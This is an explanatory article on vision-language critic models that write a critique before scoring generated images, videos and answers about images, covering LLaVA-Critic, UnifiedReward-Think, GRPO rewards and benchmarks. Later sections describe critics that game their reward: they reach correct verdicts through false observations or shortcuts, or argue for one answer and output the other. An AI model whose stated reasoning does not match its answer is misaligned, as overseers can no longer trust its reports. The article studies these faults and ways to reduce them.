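# Reward models that write a critique before scoring images, videos and multimodal answers

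## What is a critique-writing visual reward model?

A reward model predicts how much people would like an output. Developers use reward models to pick the best of several outputs, or to train the model that makes the outputs. A critique-writing visual reward model judges generated images, generated videos and answers to questions about images. It first writes an assessment in ordinary language, called the critique, and then gives a score or choice, called the verdict. It is based on a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images or video frames as input. A VLM trained for this purpose is called a critic. LLaVA-Critic, from 2024, is an early open example.

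Suppose someone asks an image generator for "four red mugs on a shelf" and gets two images. Image A has four red mugs in slightly soft focus. Image B is sharper and better lit but has only three mugs. A critique-writing reward model receives the request and both images. It might write that A matches the requested number, that B is more attractive but one mug short, and that the request explicitly specified the number, and then choose A.

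In pairwise judging, the critic sees two outputs together and chooses the better one. In pointwise judging, it gets the request and one image and returns a score, say 8 out of 10, so A and B are compared by their separate scores. Two pointwise scores can easily be equal. Pairwise verdicts can depend on which image came first, since many models lean towards one position. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives every pair to a model twice, once in each order, and counts both verdicts. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) shuffles the order and takes the majority of five runs.

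### Three designs

Not every visual reward model writes. The designs differ in what goes in and what comes out:

| Design | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | The request and one candidate | One number, no text |
| Generative reward model, verdict only | Instructions, the request and both candidates | A label such as "A" |
| Critic | Instructions, the request and one or both candidates | A critique, then a score or a label |

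*MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes how each works. In a scalar model, a VLM processes the request and the candidate, and a small added layer, the regression head, turns the VLM's final internal representation into a single number. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) is a scalar model with 7 billion parameters.

The training data for such a model rarely contain numbers. People find it easier to say which of two images they prefer than to give each a mark, so what developers have is a pile of choices. The Bradley-Terry model connects the choices to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two images, then

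P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If image A scores 1.2 and image B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the formula gives about 0.69, meaning the model predicts that roughly 69 people in 100 would choose A. The Bradley-Terry loss, which *BaseReward* (2025) writes out for multimodal reward models, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the choice people actually made. If people chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If they chose B, which the model gave a probability of only 0.31, the loss is about 1.17, and training raises B's score and lowers A's by a larger adjustment than in the first case.

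Only the difference between the scores matters here. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 give the same 0.69, so a scalar score of 1.2 has no fixed scale and means little without another score for the same request to compare it with.

A verdict-only generative model needs no extra head. It gets written instructions, the request and both images, and generates a label as it would any other word. Training raises the probability of the label that matches the human choice. The loss has the same form as before, so a model that assigns a probability of 0.69 to the label "A" when people preferred A again has a loss of about 0.37. But the generative model processes both images together to produce that probability, whereas the scalar model scored each image separately.

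A critic adds a stretch of text ahead of the label. Language models produce text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it, so the verdict now depends on the critique as well as on the images:

P(critique, verdict | input) = P(critique | input) × P(verdict | input, critique).

A critique-writing model can write different critiques of the same pair on two runs and reach different verdicts. It is also slower than a scalar model, which needs only one pass, because it has to generate a whole critique. Training is a problem too, because human preference data normally record which image won but not why. Developers either have to find critiques for the model to imitate or have it generate its own and reward those that end in the right verdict, as reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) do. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of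 reward models, also describes hybrid "semi-scalar" designs with one head for a number and another for a critique.

### Judging pictures and judging answers

Critics do two different jobs, and the same model often does both. In the first, as in the mug case, the request is text and the candidates are pictures. In the second, the question includes a picture and the candidates are text. For example, the critic might see a photograph of a shelf with the question "How many mugs are there?" and judge which of two written answers is better.

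Judging images involves both taste and checking whether the image follows the prompt. The number of mugs in a picture is a matter of fact, but how good the lighting looks is a matter of taste, and so is how much weight to give each. Someone who wants a picture for the kitchen wall may well choose the more attractive one even if it shows three mugs and the prompt asked for a different number. Hu and colleagues note that images, unlike mathematics or code, are hard to verify automatically.

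Answers about an image are often easier to check, and benchmark builders use this. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), most pairs compare a correct answer with an incorrect one. The other 654 of the 5,211 pairs compare a preferred answer with a less preferred one, where both are correct or both are wrong. A correct final answer can still come with flawed reasoning, so for questions that need specialist knowledge or mathematics, experts also read the reasoning behind each correct answer. They discarded about 40% of the remaining examples because of flaws in the reasoning.

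### Preference accuracy, ties and disagreement

Reward models are usually evaluated by preference accuracy, the share of human-labelled pairs in which the model prefers the output that people preferred. Random guessing gets 50%.

Ties make accuracy harder to interpret. On GenAI-Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two anonymous generators, voters can choose left, right, a tie or "both are bad". Random guessing among four labels is right about 25% of the time, so 45% accuracy is above chance there but below chance on a two-way choice. Accuracy also depends on whether ties are counted. If people call 20 of 100 pairs a tie, and a model that always names a winner is right on 60 of the other 80, its accuracy is 75% without the ties and 60% with them.

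The Bradley-Terry formula has no outcome for a tie. Equal scores give 0.5, which predicts that people will split evenly, not that each person will have no preference. When ranking generators in *GenAI Arena*, Jiang, Ku and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) trains its reward model with an extended formula that includes ties. For the *VideoGen-RewardBench* leaderboard, KwaiVGI asks for accuracy both with and without tied pairs, while *RubricRM* (2026) drops the "tie" and "both bad" cases before computing anything. Two accuracies on the same dataset are comparable only if ties were handled the same way.

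Disagreement among people limits how well a model can score on this measure. If 70% of people prefer image A in each pair, and the benchmark takes each label from one randomly chosen voter, a model that always picks A will match the label 70% of the time, and no model can do better on such pairs. The amount of disagreement depends on the dataset. Jiang and colleagues reviewed 303 usable votes from their site and judged 76% clearly reasonable, 17% vague (another vote would have been just as defensible) and 7% wrong. *RubricRM* later found mismatched images and incorrect labels in the same data, had three experts relabel the pairs, and kept only those where all three agreed with the original vote.

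Clearer instructions can reduce disagreement among annotators. In a pilot by Yasunaga and colleagues, annotators flagged questions that the photograph could not settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Revised instructions, which told annotators among other things to mark only major errors and omissions, raised the rate of unanimous judgments of correctness from 0.61 to 0.75. Another remedy is to discard contested pairs. Hu and colleagues removed pairs with widely spread ratings, average ratings near the midpoint or a tied majority, and kept about half of what they had collected for their three generation tasks. Agreement among annotators on the remaining pairs was 95.6%. This filtering makes the answer key trustworthy, but the benchmark then tests judgment on cases people find clear, and many everyday choices between two decent pictures are less clear.

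### What the benchmarks contain

Three of the common test sets deal with answers about images. VL-RewardBench has 1,250 pairs, of which 749 test hallucination (answers that describe things the image does not show), 318 test reasoning and 183 test general requests. Because the groups differ so much in size, results include both overall accuracy and a macro average, which is the mean of the three groups' accuracies. A model that is right on 80% of the hallucination pairs and 50% of the pairs in each other group has an overall accuracy of 68% and a macro average of 60%. Multimodal RewardBench has 5,211 pairs across general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering, with expert labels for the long free-form answers. MLLM-as-a-Judge (MLLM means multimodal large language model, another name for a VLM) tests models on scoring one answer, choosing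 between two and ranking several.

The others deal mainly with generated images and video. Multimodal RewardBench 2 has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks (text-to-image generation, image editing, mixed sequences of text and images, and reasoning with images), so it covers both jobs. GenAI-Bench is the released part of the GenAI-Arena votes, with about 1,700 on image generation, 900 on editing and 1,100 on video. VideoGen-RewardBench has about 26,500 pairs of videos from 12 text-to-video models and 420 prompts, with human labels for overall quality, visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt. ImageRewardDB contains the expert preferences between generated images used to build ImageReward, a scalar model for text-to-image generation, and is used for both training and testing.

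Some builders of these sets selected for difficulty, so accuracy on them does not estimate how often a model would be right in ordinary use. For the general and hallucination parts of VL-RewardBench, Li and colleagues ran four small VLMs over a large pool and kept only pairs that all four got wrong, before people checked the labels. Small models can therefore score well below 50% on those parts. Hu and colleagues used a milder filter for their generation tasks, dropping pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts from nine models agreed.

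### Two hopes and a doubt

Writing a critique takes more compute than producing only a score, but it might make verdicts more accurate and easier to inspect. A model that has to write down the number of mugs in each image before choosing may be less swayed by good lighting than one that goes straight to a label. An engineer can't tell from scores of 1.2 and 0.4 whether the count or the focus made the difference, but anyone can check a critique's claim that image B has three mugs by looking at the image. Wu calls critiques more expressive and interpretable than scalar rewards, but notes that some learning algorithms can't use them without further processing. Either benefit may occur without the other. A readable critique might not improve accuracy, and a critique is only useful for inspection if the verdict really follows from it.

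A critique may be only as good as the model's reading of the image. If a VLM miscounts and sees four mugs in image B, it will write that both images satisfy the request and choose the better-lit one, which is the wrong verdict even though the rest of the reasoning is sound. Writing the critique might still help a little, since each new word depends on the image as well as on the earlier words, and counting the mugs one by one could catch what a quick overall impression missed. But writing more can't recover a detail that the VLM's image processing has lost.

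Li and colleagues found some support for this worry. The models they tested failed more often on pairs that depended on basic perception, such as whether an object is in the picture, than on pairs that depended on reasoning. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the perception pairs had been filtered to keep those that small models got wrong.

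## How are critics trained on written judgments?

The most direct way to make a critic is to train a VLM on judgments from a trusted judge, so that it learns to write similar ones for new cases. Each training example contains an image, a question, one or two answers, and the judge's written assessment. The judge could be a person, but people are slow and expensive, so developers have mostly used a stronger commercial model.

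*LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, October 2024) established the approach that later open models followed. An earlier VLM, Prometheus-Vision, was trained on 150,000 pieces of feedback from OpenAI's GPT-4V to score answers against a user's criteria, but it could not follow an instruction to compare two answers. LLaVA-Critic does both across a wide range of questions about images. The team released its data, code and weights, which later critics have reused.

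### Where the judgments came from

LLaVA-Critic's training set has 113,000 examples covering 46,000 images. About 72,800 of the examples are pointwise. For each of these, the team paired a question about an image with an answer to it. The questions came from eight public datasets, which range from everyday photographs to medical images and pages of text. The answers usually came from VLFeedback, a collection of answers by twelve VLMs. The team then added an evaluation prompt that set the criteria and the scale, taken from one of seven benchmarks that already used GPT models as judges. Some prompts call for a reference answer, which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote. GPT-4o then read all of this and wrote every score and the reasons for it, without any human judgments.

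Each of the 40,100 pairwise examples starts from an existing preference. For 25,000 of them, the preference came from GPT-4V's ratings of VLFeedback answers on three dimensions. These consist of 20,000 pairs whose average ratings differed by more than 0.6 and 5,000 pairs with identical ratings, which serve as ties. People supplied the other 15,100 preferences by comparing two answers or by correcting a model's answer, in which case the corrected version counts as the better one. GPT-4o then received each pair with its preference and wrote a reason for that preference. People wrote none of the reasons in the whole dataset and decided about 13% of its verdicts.

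The training itself is ordinary fine-tuning. Xiong and colleagues started from LLaVA-OneVision, an open VLM with 7 or 72 billion parameters, and made one pass over the data in batches of 32, or roughly 3,500 updates. The loss is the cross-entropy over the tokens (words or parts of words) of the target text,

L = −Σ log p(token t | input, tokens before t),

where the sum runs over every token of the verdict and of the reasons. The verdict gets no special weight.

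### Score first or reasons first?

Written reasons can change a verdict only if the model writes them before it. In LLaVA-Critic's pairwise data they come afterwards. The target is the preference and then the reason, and a typical one opens with the words "Response B is better than response A because". By the time the model starts explaining, it has already chosen B. The formula for a critic that reasons first is reversed:

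P(verdict, reasons | input) = P(verdict | input) × P(reasons | input, verdict).

The model gives each pairwise verdict in its first clause, so the text that follows cannot change it. That text is a justification rather than a critique in the sense of the previous section.

For pointwise examples, the evaluation prompt determines whether the score or the explanation comes first. One training target discusses a caption of a small train at length and ends with "Final Score: 85". A different prompt, from the LLaVA-Wilder benchmark, requires the scores for two answers on one line, followed by the explanation. When judging two answers about a beach photograph in this format, GPT-4o, LLaVA-Critic-7B and the untrained LLaVA-OneVision-7B all gave scores of 10 and 9. The untrained model's explanation was vague, while LLaVA-Critic's included the criticism that the second answer assumed people were going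 for a swim, which the image did not show.

Training a critic to write reasons could still improve its verdicts indirectly, because the same weights produce both. Xiong and colleagues' ablation did not test this. They trained versions without the pointwise examples, without the pairwise examples and without the ties, but none without the reasons.

### How closely does LLaVA-Critic agree with people?

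The best evidence in the paper comes from MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark with human labels whose tasks and prompts were not in the training data. It draws on 14 source benchmarks and has 7,756 examples for scoring and 5,719 pairs for comparison. The scoring measure is Pearson correlation, where 1 means the model's scores rise and fall exactly in line with people's and 0 means no linear relation.

| Model | Scoring (correlation) | Pairs, with ties | Pairs, without ties |
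|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B (untrained base) | 0.151 | 42.6% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.314 | 55.6% | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B (untrained base) | 0.287 | 51.3% | 70.1% |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.393 | 57.8% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.439 | 57.7% | 73.6% |

The developers produced these figures themselves, and they had to rebuild part of the evaluation code because the benchmark's full pipeline was not public. This matters for comparisons with commercial models. In the developers' run, GPT-4V scored 71.7% on pairs without ties, level with LLaVA-Critic-72B, but it scored 77.3% in the benchmark's original report.

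On pairs without ties, training added 13.9 points to the 7B model, which had started near chance. It added only 1.4 points to the 72B model, because the 72B base could already judge pairs about as well as the trained 7B critic. Scoring improved clearly at both sizes.

The averages also hide large differences between subsets. LLaVA-Critic-7B improved most on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, where accuracy without ties rose from 46.2% to 77.1%, and on WIT, which uses images from Wikipedia (40.0% to 68.0%). Accuracy fell on charts (54.3% to 48.8%), on the mixed-skills benchmark MM-Vet (67.9% to 63.5%), and by about a point on science questions. The 72B critic also did worse on charts, and its accuracy on MM-Vet fell from 73.6% to 62.4%, even though 9,300 of the training examples came from MM-Vet's own grading prompt.

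Some of the large gains may come mostly from learning to commit to an answer, rather than from seeing or reasoning better. Xiong and colleagues observed that the untrained LLaVA-OneVision often gives the same verdict regardless of the input, such as "Tie" on one benchmark or a score of 6 on another. The ablation fits this reading, since pointwise examples alone raised the 7B model's pairwise accuracy to 66.4%, slightly more than pairwise examples alone did (65.9%), although the pointwise set was also larger. The choice of base model matters too. When LLaVA-Critic was built on the same older VLM as Prometheus-Vision, its scoring correlation was 0.228, compared with 0.213 for Prometheus-Vision.

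Two other teams tested the released model. On VL-RewardBench, Li and colleagues measured 52.9% for the 7B critic with pointwise scores and 47.4% with pairwise choices, 14.7 and 9.2 points above its base. They counted only the examples from which they could extract a pointwise score. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the benchmark's pairs were selected using the failures of four small VLMs, including a sibling of that base model. VL-RewardBench also draws partly on VLFeedback and RLHF-V, two sources of LLaVA-Critic's training data.

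LLaVA-Critic-7B did worse on the other test, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *MM-RLHF*. They used 170 pairs from their own human-annotated dataset, which includes multiple-choice questions, safety cases and videos. LLaVA-Critic-7B preferred the right answer in 45% of the pairs when scoring and 35% when comparing, against 24% for its base model and 74% for GPT-4o. They suspect it overfitted to conversations and real-world photographs, which fits the losses on charts. However, 170 pairs is a small sample, and they were also presenting a rival reward model.

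Learning to judge did little harm to the model's ordinary abilities. LLaVA-Critic-7B beat its base on four of five visual chat benchmarks and lost 2.8 points on the multiple-choice test MMStar. Its successor, *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025), reports that critic training improved answers to visual questions by 3.6% on average. Xiong and colleagues also used LLaVA-Critic to provide a training signal for other VLMs.

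### One model for images, videos and answers

LLaVA-Critic judges only text about images. In March 2025, Wang, Zang and colleagues presented UnifiedReward in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*. It also judges generated images, generated videos and answers about videos. They argued for using one model because the skills overlap. A model that is better at reading images should be better at noticing that a generated image has three mugs instead of four, and being able to judge single images helps a model judge video frames.

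They assembled about 236,000 examples, mostly by converting existing datasets:

| What the model judges | Pairwise examples | Pointwise examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 36,000 | 32,700 |
| Answers about images | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Generated videos | 10,000 | 56,600 |
| Answers about videos | 17,000 | 34,000 |

The conversion of annotations into training data differs by source. In EvalMuse, at least three annotators rate each generated image from 1 to 5 and mark which requested elements are present. Wang and colleagues averaged the ratings into a score, counted an element as present if two annotators agreed, and paired the best-rated and worst-rated images for each prompt. For another image dataset, they ranked the image with more votes first. All 50,000 examples of answers about images come from LLaVA-Critic's data, where GPT models made most of the judgments, although Wang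 and colleagues call the collection a human preference dataset.

Pairwise targets all use the sentence "image X is better than image Y", with "video" or "response" replacing "image" where appropriate. Pointwise targets keep the scale and style of their source, and the instructions specify which to follow. Wang and colleagues kept written justifications where a source had them. At most 70,000 examples, from LLaVA-Critic and the video dataset LiFT-HRA, can include these, so at least 70% of the training examples give only a verdict. UnifiedReward can write a short rationale, which takes about three seconds instead of one, but it is closer to a verdict-only generative model than its place in this family suggests. Its successor, UnifiedReward-Think, adds long reasoning.

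To test whether the tasks help each other, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision-7B on one task at a time and then on everything. They also ran a control in which the single-task models repeated their data until they had received as many updates as the full model. The figures are accuracies in percent, without ties for generated images and videos:

| Test set | Base | One task | One task, more updates | All tasks |
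|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about images (VL-RewardBench) | 29.6 | 47.4 | 49.0 | 66.1 |
| Answers about videos (ShareGPTVideo) | 48.2 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 84.0 |
| Generated images (GenAI-Bench) | 53.2 | 64.0 | 65.0 | 70.9 |
| Generated videos (VideoGen-RewardBench) | 50.2 | 62.4 | 63.1 | 79.3 |

The paper labels the last row of its control GenAI-Bench, but the figures match its VideoGen-RewardBench results. The first row lists the full model's overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench as 66.1%, but the paper's accuracies for the benchmark's three groups, weighted by group size, average about 71%.

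The control rules out longer training as the explanation, but not more data, because it repeated 50,000 examples rather than using 236,000 different ones. In a more informative experiment from the same paper, a joint model trained on only 10,000 examples per task (40,000 in total) reached 58.1% on VL-RewardBench, well above the 47.4% from training on 50,000 examples of the benchmark's task alone. On generated images and answers about videos, it came within two points of single-task models trained on at least five times as much data for the task. If the two experiments used the same accuracy measure, the tasks do help each other.

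Transfer also occurs without joint training. A model trained only to judge answers about images scored 61.8% on judging generated images, close to the 64.0% scored by a model trained on generated images. Part of this transfer could come from learning to pick a winner, as with LLaVA-Critic. The mix of training tasks also needs some care. When Wang and colleagues kept generated-video examples at 10,000 and raised every other task from 10,000 to 30,000, accuracy on generated videos fell from 71.5% to 69.8%.

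### What imitation leaves out

A critic trained to imitate a teacher model also learns the teacher's mistakes. Training made LLaVA-Critic-7B score more like GPT-4o, raising the correlation between their scores from 0.364 to 0.732 on seven benchmarks whose grading prompts were in the training data. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, the correlation with human scores was 0.314 for LLaVA-Critic-7B and 0.439 for GPT-4o. The tasks differ, so the two sets of correlations are not strictly comparable, but a close copy of GPT-4o would still often disagree with people. Visual errors can also get into the training text. For example, the train caption is criticized in its assessment for describing the train as travelling when it is "stationary", which a still photograph can hardly establish.

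Another weakness of the pairwise reasons is that GPT-4o knew which answer had won before writing them. It could produce a plausible reason even for a wrong label, or one unrelated to why the annotator preferred that answer, and a critic trained on such text learns to defend a verdict.

Reasons written by people would avoid much of this, but they are scarce and short. For MM-RLHF, more than 50 annotators worked for two months, and a single question with long answers took over eight minutes on average. Zhang and colleagues found the resulting reasons accurate but too terse to be good training targets, so they had GPT-4o expand them and told it not to add anything speculative. Their model writes its critique first, then a scoring head takes the question, answer and critique as input and outputs a number.

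Each version of the model was scored by the share of questions for which it put every pair of answers in the right order. That share was 50% without critiques, 57% after training on the annotators' own short reasons, and 67% after training on the expanded ones. It rose to 87% when the scoring head received the human reasons at judging time instead of the model's own critiques. An automatic judge would have no human reasons to read, and those reasons may give the ranking away, but the result does show that the score follows the critique and that the model's critiques were a weak point. The test has only about fifty questions, so the difference between 50% and 57% is three or four questions.

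Even with more and better text, the loss function would still reward matching the teacher's words whether or not they matter. Suppose the target critique describes image B as "sharper" and as having "three" mugs. If the model gives "three" a probability of 0.5 because it can't distinguish three mugs from four, the loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If it gives "sharper" a probability of 0.25 because "crisper" and "clearer" would do just as well, the loss on that token is 1.39. The harmless choice of adjective therefore adds twice as much to the loss as the uncertainty about the count, which decides the verdict.

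Reinforcement learning can reward the critic only for reaching the right verdict, so the critic does not have to imitate the teacher's phrasing. But with only two answers to choose from, the critic can easily pick the right one by luck. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that a text-only judge can write an unreliable critique and still choose correctly, and that training then reinforces the critique as well as the choice.

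## How does reinforcement learning teach a critic to reason?

In reinforcement learning, the critic writes its own critiques, each critique receives a reward, and training makes critiques with higher rewards more likely. The reward can be as simple as one point if the critique ends by choosing the image people preferred, and zero otherwise.

Reinforcement learning can only reward critiques that a model already writes, and UnifiedReward had learned mostly from verdicts without reasoning. In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) turned it into UnifiedReward-Think, a critic that reasons at length before each verdict. They assumed that a VLM can already reason this way and only needs training to bring the ability out.

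### UnifiedReward-Think's three stages

The cold start uses 5,000 pairs of generated images. For each pair and its prompt, GPT-4o wrote a long critique and a verdict, and the team kept only critiques whose verdict matched the human label. GPT-4o had to pick the winner itself, whereas it was given the winner when it wrote LLaVA-Critic's pairwise reasons. Each critique scores both images out of 10 on several dimensions, such as fit to the prompt, aesthetics and authenticity, then chooses the image with the higher total. UnifiedReward learned to imitate these critiques with the usual token-by-token loss. The team left out videos and written answers at this stage, expecting the model to apply the format to them too.

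Rejection sampling then covers all four kinds of judging. The model wrote critiques for about 100,000 further examples: roughly 38,000 on generated images, 16,000 on generated videos, 30,000 on answers about images (from LLaVA-Critic's data) and 17,000 on answers about videos. The team discarded critiques that ended in the wrong verdict and fine-tuned the model on the rest, so at this stage it learns from its own critiques instead of GPT-4o's.

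The examples that the model got wrong go to the last stage, GRPO.

### How GRPO works

For each pair, the model writes N critiques, and in this case N is eight. The reward for each critique is

r = r_format + r_accuracy.

The format point requires the reasoning and the answer to stand inside the right markers. The accuracy point requires the answer to match the human label. GRPO then compares each reward with the others in the group:

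A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_N)) / std(r_1, …, r_N).

A_i is called the advantage of critique i, and std is the standard deviation. Suppose all eight critiques have the right format and six reach the right verdict. The rewards are six 2s and two 1s, with a mean of 1.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each right critique has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.43, or about +0.58, and each wrong one has −0.75 / 0.43, or about −1.73. On a harder pair, with two right and six wrong, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one.

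The update raises the probability of critiques with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. For each critique, training maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A) − β × KL.

Here ρ is the critique's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ within a narrow band around 1, so once a good critique has become somewhat more likely, raising its probability further does not improve the objective. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a fixed reference model, and β, which the team set to 0.04, is the weight of the penalty for drifting.

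If all eight critiques are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. The team therefore filters out easy pairs first. When a model judges a pair correctly 95% of the time, all eight critiques will be right in about 66% of groups. When it judges a pair correctly half the time, all eight agree in under 1% of groups. The model also learns nothing from a pair it always gets wrong, because there is no correct judgment to reinforce. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning can only amplify abilities a model already has, and they think going beyond those abilities will take more high-quality written critiques.

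Training on the model's mistakes also concentrates labelling errors. Suppose 7% of labels are wrong, the rate that Jiang and colleagues found among GenAI-Arena votes, and the model picks the better output in 80% of pairs, whether or not the label is correct. It will disagree with the label on 18.6% of pairs because the model is wrong and on 5.6% because the label is wrong. About 23% of the pairs that count as mistakes therefore have a wrong label, and GRPO rewards the model for choosing the worse output in them.

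### What each stage added

The developers measured accuracy after every stage. The figures are percentages, without ties for generated images and videos:

| Stage | Generated images (GenAI-Bench) | Generated videos (GenAI-Bench) | Generated videos (VideoGen-RewardBench) | Answers about images (VL-RewardBench, overall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 70.9 | 77.2 | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| After cold start | 68.6 | 75.3 | 76.8 | 66.9 |
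| After rejection sampling | 72.0 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 72.1 |
| After GRPO | 72.5 | 82.3 | 80.5 | 73.8 |

Accuracy fell on every task after the cold start, including generated images, the only task the 5,000 critiques covered. The lack of critiques for videos and answers therefore can't fully explain the drop. A more likely explanation is that the model had replaced a well-practised way of reaching a verdict with one that depends on a long text it had only just learned to write by imitating GPT-4o. If that text gives a score of 9 where it should give a 6, the error goes into the total and can change the verdict.

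*LLaVA-Critic-R1* tests the effect of format alone more cleanly, by running GRPO with a reward only for the format on a model that had no earlier training as a judge. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 55.6% on VL-RewardBench and fell from 71.8% to 69.6% on MM-RLHF's test pairs. With the verdict rewarded too, accuracy reached 61.5% and 74.7%, respectively.

Wang and colleagues credit GRPO with the largest gains in UnifiedReward-Think, but their results are less clear. Rejection sampling added more than GRPO in every column of the results, though part of its gain only recovered what the cold start had lost. Measured from the original UnifiedReward, GRPO contributed more on generated videos, and rejection sampling contributed more on the other two tasks.

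On VL-RewardBench, almost all of the improvement came from the hallucination pairs, where accuracy first fell from 58.1% to 56.7%, then rose to 64.9% and 72.7%. Accuracy on the reasoning pairs rose only from 65.1% to 66.0%. Weighting the three groups' accuracies by size gives overall figures of about 62.6%, 61.7%, 66.9% and 71.8%, which don't match the published ones. The stages rank in the same order either way, but the total gain is about 9 points instead of the published 6.3.

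### Do summed scores tie the verdict to the reasoning?

GRPO assigns one advantage to a whole critique, so it can't separate good reasoning from a lucky verdict. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models can write plausible reasoning and then choose an answer by some shortcut. To address this, they have the critic score each candidate on several criteria and choose the one with the higher total. In one example, the critic compares two pictures of a boy eating ramen. It gives the first 9 for fit to the prompt, 8 for aesthetics and 9 for authenticity, and the second 8, 7 and 7, so the first wins by 26 to 22. They argue that because the verdict follows from the scores, checking the verdict implicitly checks the reasoning.

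A critique's totals make one kind of failure easy to spot. If the totals are 26 for the first image and 22 for the second, and the critique then picks the second, it contradicts itself. But the reward has no term that penalizes this, so a critic could add wrongly or ignore its totals and still get both points if its final answer matched the label.

The sum also does not connect the scores to the image. In the earlier example, picture A has the requested four mugs in soft focus, and picture B is sharper but has three. Suppose the critic writes that both images show four mugs and gives each 9 for fit. It then describes A as the sharper picture and gives it 8 for aesthetics against 7 for B, so A wins by 17 to 16. The verdict and the arithmetic are right, but both observations are false. The critique still earns the full reward of 2, the same as one that counted the mugs correctly.

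Over many pairs, critiques with accurate observations should still earn more reward. If they reached the right verdict 90% of the time and critiques with false observations did so 55% of the time, the accurate ones would earn 0.35 points more on average. Training would favour them, but it would also reward more than half of the critiques with false observations. The gain on hallucination pairs fits the idea that rewarding verdicts indirectly improves observation. It could also come from familiar material, since LLaVA-Critic's data and VL-RewardBench share some sources.

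### What other critics are rewarded for

Other developers changed the reward, the data or both. LLaVA-Critic-R1 learned from about 40,000 pairs without a cold start. MSRL, from March 2026, learned mostly from text. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, added a check that the verdict agrees with the critique, and Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, rewarded critiques that persuade another model. Their formulas give these rewards to a critique in the correct format:

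| Critic | Right verdict, critique supports it | Right verdict, critique favours the other candidate | Wrong verdict, critique supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward-Think | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| MSRL (task correctly named) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| R1-Reward | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Listener-rewarded critic | 1.5 to 1.75 | 1.5 | 1 |

The different rewards in the first three rows produce the same advantages in GRPO once the model reliably follows the format. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so six rewards of 1 and two of 0.1 again give advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. LLaVA-Critic-R1's weights of 0.9 for the verdict and 0.1 for the format matter only while some critiques in a group still break the format.

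### Checking that the verdict follows

During training, Zhang and colleagues saw their critic argue that response 2 was better and then answer "1". Since the reward covers only the answer, they argue, the model may learn that its reasoning and its answer need not be connected. They therefore had another VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, check every critique for agreement with its verdict, and used the reward

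r = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format.

Because the formula multiplies consistency by the result, a critic can't earn points for arguing consistently towards the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues report heavy hallucination and unstable evaluations without the consistency term, but give no accuracy figure for that version.

Gambashidze and colleagues use a graded signal. A frozen VLM, which they call the listener, receives the images, the prompt and the critique without its final answer. It then gives a probability p that the correct image is the better one, and the reward is

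r = r_format + 0.5 × r_accuracy + 0.5 × max(0, p − 0.5).

Suppose six critiques in a group of eight reach the right verdict. Four of them convince the listener (p = 0.9), while the other two, like the two with wrong verdicts, leave it at 0.5 or below. The four convincing critiques each get a reward of 1.7 and an advantage of about +0.79. The two that are right but unconvincing get 1.5 and about +0.09, and the two wrong ones get 1.0 and about −1.66. Under the simpler reward, all six right critiques would have had an advantage of +0.58, including the two that now get almost no reinforcement.

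The listener also produces a training signal when every verdict is right. If six convincing critiques score 1.7 and two unconvincing ones score 1.5, their advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, the same as if the last two verdicts had been wrong. Normalisation turns a small difference in persuasiveness into a large correction, so an unreliable listener could seriously harm training on easy pairs.

To test the method, Gambashidze and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a random 16% of the image pairs in HPSv2, a large preference dataset made with older image generators. On ImageReward's test set, the listener raised accuracy only from 67.2% to 67.4%, too small a difference to mean much. On 5,139 pairs that came from newer generators and on which people largely agreed, accuracy rose from 72% to 76% (each with a stated margin of 1.2 points). When the researchers replaced the reasoning with a fixed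 sentence, accuracy fell to 70% for the listener-trained critic but did not fall for the ordinary one, so training with the listener had made the verdict depend more on the critique.

A text model that compared each critique with its answer found contradictions in 8.3% of cases with the listener, only slightly fewer than the 10.1% without it. The text model saw no images, so it could not tell whether the critiques were true.

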